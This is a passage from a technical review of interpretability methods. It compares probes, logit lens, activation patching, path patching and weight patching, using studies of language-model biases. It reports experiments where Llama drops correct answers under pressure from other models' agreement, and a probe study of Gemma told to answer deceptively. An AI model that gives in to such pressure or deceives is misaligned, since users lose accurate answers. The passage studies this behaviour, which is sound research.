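A failed steering attempt doesn't rule a layer out either. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, adding a probe's direction to the stream changed no answers at any strength. But replacing one prompt's activation with another's did change them, mostly at particular layers. Those layers held information the model used, but not along the direction the probe had found.

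Probing and patching can also seem to agree when they don't support the same location. *It's How You Ask* reports that probes for gender-associated language peaked at layer 5, and it treats this as agreeing with its patching results. But the patching effect was almost flat across layers 0 to 7, so it doesn't support layer 5 over the other layers in that range.

### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

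A probe's direction can contain both parts the model uses and parts it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it output "True" or "False". The probe used the residual stream at the last position after layer 20.

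Tiwari and colleagues divided the activation into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of *features*. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the prompt. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each one would affect the score of "True" minus that of "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

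Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did, so a researcher who looked only at the probe would have been wrong about which features mattered to the model. The gap was smaller on statements not used for the ranking, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

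The probe ranking did poorly partly because it ignored how strongly each feature was active. A feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by its match with the probe. A feature with a match of 0.9 and a strength of 0 contributes nothing, while one with a match of 0.3 and a strength of 10 contributes 3. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features using both quantities, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features in the same comparison. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1%.

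This probe had found a direction that matters, but the features most closely aligned with it may not be the ones responsible. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues tested only layer 20, next to the layer where earlier researchers had found the highest probe accuracy, so their results can't show whether layers near such a peak matter more than others.

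### A probe that succeeds at every layer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared layers directly in Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model that handles text and images. They wanted to know whether the model uses representations from its visual training when it works on text-only problems. They computed the direction from the average text token to the average image token and removed it from the stream, one layer at a time.

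Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation problems, which describe a series of steps and turns, by 27.6 percentage points, but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing it at layer 6 or layer 7 lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points, and removing it at layers 0 to 4 lowered navigation accuracy by no more than 6 points. Removing it at layer 20 had almost no effect.

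A probe on the full activation at the last position distinguished navigation prompts from logical ones with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. This is easy because the navigation prompts contain words like "left" and "forward", while the logical ones contain "True" and "and". Because the accuracy is the same at every layer, it doesn't show that layer 5 matters more than layer 20.

A probe restricted to the removed direction also scored 100% at layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a case where probing and intervention agree. The two methods agree only loosely, because the restricted probe averaged 98% over layers 7 to 15, higher than its average over layers 0 to 6, and in the early layers it beat probes on random directions by at most about one standard deviation. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a search based on probe accuracy would have discarded the direction with the strongest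 causal effect. That direction separated the two tasks with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

The layer-5 intervention may have disrupted how Chameleon gives its answers as well as its spatial reasoning, though it did not do so on the logical expressions. The navigation problems are yes-or-no questions about whether the steps lead back to the start, so guessing would score about 50%. Losing spatial information alone should leave a model near that level, but Chameleon's score fell from 42% to about 14%.

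Zhang and colleagues also trained probes within the navigation problems, so the type of task could not reveal the answer. In the model Emu3, a probe predicted whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start with 90% accuracy, but the model answered only 12% to 18% of the problems correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information and fails to use it. However, the probe was most accurate at the embedding layer, before the network had done any real computation, so it may have relied on simple cues in the wording instead of a position the model had computed.

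### Whether better-fitted probes solve the problem

Some of these failures may come from how researchers fit probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an ordinary linear probe tends to rely on directions that hardly vary, and that a penalty on large weights reduces this tendency. For a probe that predicts a number, the weight on each principal component of the activations (one of a set of uncorrelated directions) is

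w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, var is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. With λ above zero, the method is called *ridge regression*.

Suppose the model uses a component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Another component, which it doesn't use, has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so its direction points almost entirely along the unused component. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001, and the direction is close to the one the model uses.

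Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took two people born in different decades and replaced the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move to the second person's. With the ordinary probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best ridge probe it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to change the answer. The ridge direction was 26° from that trained direction, while the ordinary probe's was 85° from it.

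Testing a probe on new data does not always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose sharply on new people. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the ordinary probe predicted new data about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though steering along the ordinary probe's direction had almost no effect.

This is a good reason to regularise probes, and to distrust a null result from steering along an unregularised one. But decodability still isn't sufficient evidence, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by intervening with each candidate probe and keeping the one that worked best, and they chose the layer by intervention too. Their theory covers probes that predict a continuous number, while most bias probes sort prompts into categories. They also tested only one full-sized language model.

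A penalty is also limited to the activation a researcher chose to probe, where it can make the probe favour a direction the model uses over one it does not use. In the final layers of the counting network, replacing an object token's whole activation had no effect on the answer, so choosing a better direction within that activation would not have helped.

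## Pressure from other models: what patching locates and how far upstream a source lies

Some applications let language models read one another's answers before giving their own. A model that would have been right alone may then switch to a wrong answer because the others agree on it. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, traced this bias through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the logit lens and a patching sweep, which repeats the same patch at one layer after another. The sweep shows that the other models' influence reaches the last position at layers 14 to 18. It can't show where Llama formed that influence, because the patches did not include the tokens of the other models' arguments.

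### Three models that agree on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo used 400 MMLU questions on history, government and philosophy. Given only the question, Llama assigned the correct letter a probability above 0.8 in every case. For each question, they chose one wrong answer and had three other models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) write two or three persuasive sentences for it. They put these arguments into the user's message under the models' names and added that all three agreed. The prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", so the next token would be a letter.

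Under pressure from this jury, as the researchers call it, Llama switched to the wrong answer on 75.75% of the questions. A question counts as switched if Llama's activation at layer 25 is closer to the typical activation for the chosen wrong letter than to the one for the correct letter, regardless of which letter Llama gave. The rate therefore depends on a readout, though from a late layer. The average probability of the correct letter fell by 0.764, which suggests a similar rate at the output. The bias may be stronger, because about one in six of the arguments accidentally supported the correct answer, according to a check by another model. On the 264 questions without such an argument, the rate was 85.23%.

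The claim of agreement seems to matter more than the arguments. When Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the names and the closing line, Llama's switch rate fell to 35.75%. Restoring only the closing line raised it to 81.00%. When one of the three named models argued for the correct answer instead, Llama switched on 5.25% of the questions.

### An average can hide the onset layer

With the three named models, the lens shows an onset at layer 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo define the onset as the earliest layer at which the wrong answer's probability exceeds the correct one's by more than 0.03 and keeps that lead for at least three layers. Some kinds of pressure have no onset layer by this rule, even though Llama switches its answer on nearly half of the questions.

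| Pressure on Llama | Questions switched (%) | Onset layer |
|---|---|---|
| Jury, presented as the output of a tool | 98.00 | 16 |
| Jury, presented as Llama's own earlier messages | 97.75 | 17 |
| Unnamed jury with the closing line | 81.00 | 17 |
| Named jury | 75.75 | 17 |
| Unnamed jury with weak arguments | 45.50 | None |
| User's assertion, repeated to match the jury's length | 45.50 | None |
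| User's assertion | 44.00 | None |
| Unnamed arguments without the closing line | 35.75 | None |

The gap in the rule is presumably an average over all 400 questions, since each kind of pressure has a single onset layer. Suppose that by layer 20 the lens gives the leading answer a probability of 0.90 and its rival 0.05. If the wrong answer leads on 45% of the questions and the correct answer on the other 55%, the average gap is

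0.45 × 0.85 − 0.55 × 0.85 = −0.085.

The wrong answer is less probable on average, so the rule finds no onset, although it would find one on each switched question separately. With these probabilities, the average gap could exceed 0.03 only if more than about 52% of the answers switched. The results across 16 kinds of pressure fit this explanation, since those with an onset layer all had switching rates of at least 70.25% and those without one had rates of at most 46%.

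Averaging can also make an onset appear to move. On science questions that require calculation, a user's assertion alone switched 65.5% of the answers, and the onset was at layer 16. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe this as a shift of 11 layers from the humanities questions, whose onset is listed as layer 27 in an appendix but is missing from the main table. But the average would cross the threshold earlier simply because more questions switched. Patching on 50 of the science questions gave the same window as for the jury, so the mechanism may not have moved. Calculating the onset only for questions that switched would show whether the shift comes from averaging.

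### What the patching sweep shows

For the sweep, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran each question without the jury and copied the stream at the last position, after one layer at a time, into the run with the jury. They then measured how much of its lost probability the correct letter regained.

| Patched layer | Gain in the correct letter's probability | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | About 0 | About 0% |
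| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 | About 97% |

Mistral-7B showed a rise over the same layers.

The recovery of about 97% is unsurprising, because a patch this late has to restore most of the clean answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched activation already reflects clean versions of all the layers before it. The patch at layer 18 therefore undoes everything the jury changed at the last position up to that point, whichever layer changed it. The result does show that the transfer is nearly finished by layer 18. Later heads could still attend to the jury's text, which the patch leaves in place, but they apparently add little.

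The start of recovery, between layers 12 and 14, is more informative. After an earlier patch, later heads bring the jury's influence to the last position again. In the six-layer network, a patch at the last position likewise starts to work at layer 3, where a head copies the signal, although layer 1 computed it at the cue token. So the jury's influence reaches the last position around layer 14, but Llama may have formed it in earlier layers, at the tokens of the arguments or the closing line.

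Some of the recovery at layers 17 and 18 may have a different explanation. In the same model, Chen and colleagues found that usable information about the correct letter reaches the last position at about layer 17, so a patch there may restore the answer by supplying it directly. This is less likely at layers 14 and 16, which makes the recovery there better evidence about the jury. (The two studies may number the layers differently by one.)

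Kumarappan and Mujoo contrast their window with the late shift that Li and colleagues reported for a single user's opinion, and conclude that pressure from several models acts earlier than one user's opinion does. But Li and colleagues measured the late shift with the lens, which gives about the same layers in both studies. Patching finds an even earlier start for a single user's opinion, at about layer 12.

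When Kumarappan and Mujoo patched attention and MLP outputs separately in layers 14 to 18, attention accounted for the effect. Patching it at layer 14 raised the correct letter's probability by 0.230, and patching it at layer 17 raised it by 0.547. The MLP patches had no detectable effect. We would expect this from a transfer, since only attention can move information to the last position. MLPs could still contribute to the bias by processing the jury's claim at its own tokens.

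A probe points to a much earlier layer than patching does. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe on four kinds of jury prompt to predict whether Llama would switch, and it reached an AUC of 0.854 at layer 8. Patching had no effect even at layers 10 to 12, so the model either didn't use what the probe detected or could obtain it again later. The probe could also score well by telling the kinds of prompt apart, because their switching rates ranged from 75.75% to 98%. Predicting from the kind of prompt alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. On the named jury alone, a probe at layer 10 reached only 0.692.

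### Closer comparisons and the tokens before the last

A prompt with a jury differs from one without in many ways, including its length. Kumarappan and Mujoo also compared two prompts that both contained three models' arguments, one unanimous and one with a dissenter that gave the correct answer. They again patched the last position, using 50 questions. Moving the dissenter run's state into the unanimous run at layers 14 to 18 raised the correct letter's average probability from 0.176 to 0.599. The reverse patch lowered it from 0.842 to 0.595 but had almost no effect at layers 10 to 12. The window therefore doesn't depend on only one prompt having a jury.

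Inputs that share a window can still be processed differently further upstream. With four models in the jury, three of them wrong, Llama switched its answer on 12.75% of the questions when the arguments were in the user's message and on 60.25% when they appeared as Llama's own earlier messages. Patching gave a rise at layers 14 to 18 for both formats, and Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that a single circuit is responsible, with a different threshold for each format. But a shared window shows only that the influence arrives at similar layers. Llama could process the arguments differently at their own tokens in each format and then send the results to the last position through the same layers.

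Their account of what the jury does has a similar limit. They used a sparse autoencoder to reset 100 features at layer 19 to the average values they have without the jury, which lowered the wrong answer's probability by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only features that the jury had weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, and resetting only those it had strengthened lowered it by 2.3. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the pressure suppresses normal reasoning rather than activating a separate circuit for sycophancy. But the transfer is over by layer 19, so the experiment can't rule out a signal that arrived at layer 14, suppressed other features at layer 17, and was no longer important by layer 19. Resetting the features also raised the correct answer's probability by only 3.5 points, so most of the probability that the wrong answer lost went to the other wrong answers.

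### Replacing the whole prompt

A sweep can also place a bias too early. In *It's How You Ask*, GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One version might begin "Let's compose an email together", while the other gives a direct instruction. The researchers then copied activations from one version to the other in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Patching layers 0 to 7 had a large effect, which they took as evidence that those layers contribute most to the effect of gender-associated wording.

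The study does not state which token positions the researchers patched, and the interpretation of the result depends on which ones they were. If they had patched only the last position, we would expect little effect in the earliest layers and a larger one in later layers, as in the jury experiment. Instead, the curve starts high, stays almost flat and then declines.

If the sweep patched every position, the large effect at layer 0 has a trivial explanation. Before the first layer, the stream contains only the vectors for the words of the prompt (and, in some models, their positions), so replacing all of them gives the model the other prompt. Patching all positions after a later layer, whether layer 1 or layer 20, also makes the rest of the network continue exactly as it would have with the other prompt. In the six-layer network, replacing the stream at both the cue token and the last position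 removes the bias at every layer. Such a sweep measures the same total difference between the two prompts at each layer, so a large effect at layer 0 doesn't mean that layer 0 computes anything important.

A perfect exchange would give a completely flat curve, but the study's curve was not quite flat. The rewritten prompts often differ in length, so their tokens do not line up, and copying activations by position number could put one word's state in place of another's. An early patch would leave more layers in which this could disrupt the output. The decline could also mean that the patch covered the words of the request but not the last position, which gradually receives information from them. Under either explanation, the early peak would not identify the layers that turn a style of wording into a simpler reply.

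Patching each position separately at each layer would avoid both errors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this in a study of how models count letters in words. It changes the word, the letter or both without changing the prompt's structure, then patches the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLPs across all token positions. For the jury, a researcher could change only the letter named in the closing line. Early patches would probably have an effect only at that letter. If a patch at a later token of the closing line began to have an effect before layer 14, Llama would have moved the claim to that token or processed it there before sending it to the last position.

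### Tracing one component's effect on another

Finding the right position doesn't show how components there affect later ones, but *path patching* can test such a connection. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such cases. Although the model is old and this preference is correct, the experiment is a clear example of early heads influencing late ones.

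Ordinary patching changes what a head sends to every later component. In path patching, only a chosen target receives the changed output, and the researcher holds the other heads' outputs fixed on the way there. Wang and colleagues took the changed outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no repeated name to rule out. They then worked backwards from the answer:

1. With the final logits as the target, a few heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive effect. These *name mover heads* attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy the name into the output.
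2. With the name movers' queries as the target, four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. They attend from the last position to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to "John".
3. Earlier heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before.

A method that looks only for components that write the answer would find layers 9 and 10. The signal that directs those layers starts to reach the last position two layers earlier, at layer 7, and the model detects the repetition before that, at another token. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the signal from layers 7 and 8 mostly encodes whether to avoid the first or the second name in the opening clause. The lens would have trouble reading an answer from this signal because it largely encodes a position rather than a name.

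Ordinary patching cannot always establish such a chain. Suppose that patching head A changes the answer, and so does patching a later head B that reads from A. Heimersheim and Nanda note that A could act entirely through B. A could also write the answer directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output can, because the answer changes only if A writes it directly.

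Path patching could therefore test part of the proposed mechanism for the jury. Attention at layers 14 and 17 had the largest effects of its own. If heads in layer 14 influence where heads in layer 17 attend, patching only the path from the earlier heads' outputs to the later heads' queries should recover part of the correct answer.

The method finds only the kinds of connections a researcher tests. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads but did not intervene on individual MLPs along the paths. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made GPT-2 unable to do the task, so the heads alone do not explain the behaviour.

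### Which weights carry a trained behaviour

All these interventions change activations, which depend on both the prompt and the weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead asked which weight changes from training produced a behaviour. They compared base versions of Llama with versions trained to follow instructions, on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. For each head or neuron, they copied its trained weights into the base model, left the other weights unchanged and ran the same prompt.

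To score the result, they first found a direction that represents the instruction in the trained model, by comparing its activations with and without the instruction. They then measured how closely the stream at a chosen layer matched that direction. If F is this match, the effect of a component c is the average of

[F(base model with c's trained weights) − F(base model)] / [F(trained model) − F(base model)].

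A value of 1 means that the component's weights alone reproduce the trained model's match, and 0 means that they contribute nothing by themselves.

The six-layer network shows how moving weights differs from activation patching. Suppose training taught the MLP in layer 1 to write v and left layers 3 and 5 unchanged. Copying the trained model's output at any of these three layers into the base model would restore the full bias of 2.4. Moving a layer's weights would restore it only for layer 1, because the other two layers have the same weights in both models. The table gives the final logit difference after moving one component's weights, for three possible effects of training.

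| What training changed | Layer 1 weights moved | Layer 3 weights moved | Layer 5 weights moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 begins to write v | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 5 begins to respond to v | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training changed only layer 5, weight patching identifies a late layer, even though the signal still starts in layer 1. If training changed both layers, neither component restores the bias without the other, so patching them one at a time locates neither.

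In the experiments on capital letters, activation patching mainly found attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly found MLP neurons in shallow layers. Restoring the top heads alone recovered little of the behaviour, considerably less than restoring the neurons ranked highest by weight patching. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons carry much of what training added and that middle-layer heads collect and route it.

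The difference between heads and neurons may be partly due to the method. Sun and colleagues moved all three sets of weights that determine when a neuron is active and what it writes. They moved only the query and output weights for each head, leaving out the keys and values because several heads may share them. A head that training changed mainly through its keys or values would therefore look unimportant.

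The neuron rankings are also approximate. Testing every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 20 days on the researchers' hardware, so they used gradients to estimate the effects in 28 seconds. The estimates agreed with exact tests on about 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model and 49% in the largest model.

### What each method locates

| Method | What it locates | Typical misreading |
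|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The layer where a preference becomes output-ready | Taking this layer for the source |
| Probe | Layers from which a classifier can recover a property | Assuming that the model uses the property there |
| Direct logit attribution | Components that write the answer | Assuming that they also choose it |
| Patching the last position, layer by layer | The layers where an influence reaches that position | Taking arrival for formation |
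| Patching all positions together | The total difference between two prompts | Taking a large early effect as evidence for the early layers |
| Patching each position separately | The tokens that carry the difference at each depth | Assuming that a token computes what it only carries |
| Ablation | Components that the behaviour depends on | Dismissing a component because others compensate for it |
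| Path patching | The effect of one component through a chosen connection | Treating the earliest component found as the first cause |
| Weight patching | Components whose trained weights are enough to restore a behaviour | Ignoring weights that training left unchanged or that work only together |
| Steering or editing | Places where an intervention can change the answer | Taking a successful correction as proof of origin |

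### How far upstream a source lies

Each cause that these methods find has an earlier one. Llama gives the wrong letter because of an influence that reaches the last position from about layer 14. That influence comes from the jury's text, which Kumarappan and Mujoo put in the prompt. Llama responds to the text as it does because of its weights, and these come from training on particular data. Nothing in the network marks one point in this chain as the source, so a researcher has to choose where to stop. In the six-layer network, different rules lead to different places:

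- The earliest difference between the biased and unbiased runs is the cue itself, before layer 1. This is true of every bias that a cue produces, so it says nothing about the network.
- The first component to turn different cues into the same signal is the MLP in layer 1, provided that it writes v for several wordings of the cue. Exchanging its output between two such wordings should leave the bias unchanged.
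- The influence first reaches the last position at layer 3.
- The preference first becomes output-ready at layer 5.
- The weights that training changed could be in any of these layers, depending on what the model could already do.

The rule about different cues comes closest to the ordinary idea of where a model computes a bias, because it identifies the point where the model stops representing particular words and starts representing what they have in common. But the result depends on which cues a researcher considers equivalent. For the jury, "All three models agree" and "Experts agree" might produce the same signal in early layers, while a plain assertion by the user might produce it only in later ones.

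Patching always depends on such a choice because it traces only the difference between two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it misses components that do the same thing in both. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the results also vary with how researchers alter the prompt and which measure they use.

The jury's effect has several possible sources, depending on which prompts are compared. Comparing prompts with and without the jury traces everything the jury adds. Comparing a unanimous jury with a divided one traces the effect of the dissenter, and comparing the two message formats would trace why Llama gives more weight to claims in its own earlier messages. Each comparison could identify different tokens and components, and all of these results could be correct.

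The choice of models matters in the same way. Under pressure from the named jury, Llama's base version switched on 75.9% of the questions it could answer confidently, almost the same rate as the assistant version. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the bias comes from the original training on text rather than the later assistant training. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's base version rarely switched in response to other cues, so this conclusion may not extend to every kind of pressure. Weight patching between the two Llama versions would have almost no difference in switching to trace. In Gemma-2-9B, the base version switched on 56.5% of the questions and the assistant version on 15.2%. Researchers patching weights between those versions would therefore be looking for weights that help the assistant resist the jury, and could miss whatever makes the base model give in. To find out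 which part of the original training produced that tendency, they would have to compare models trained on different text.
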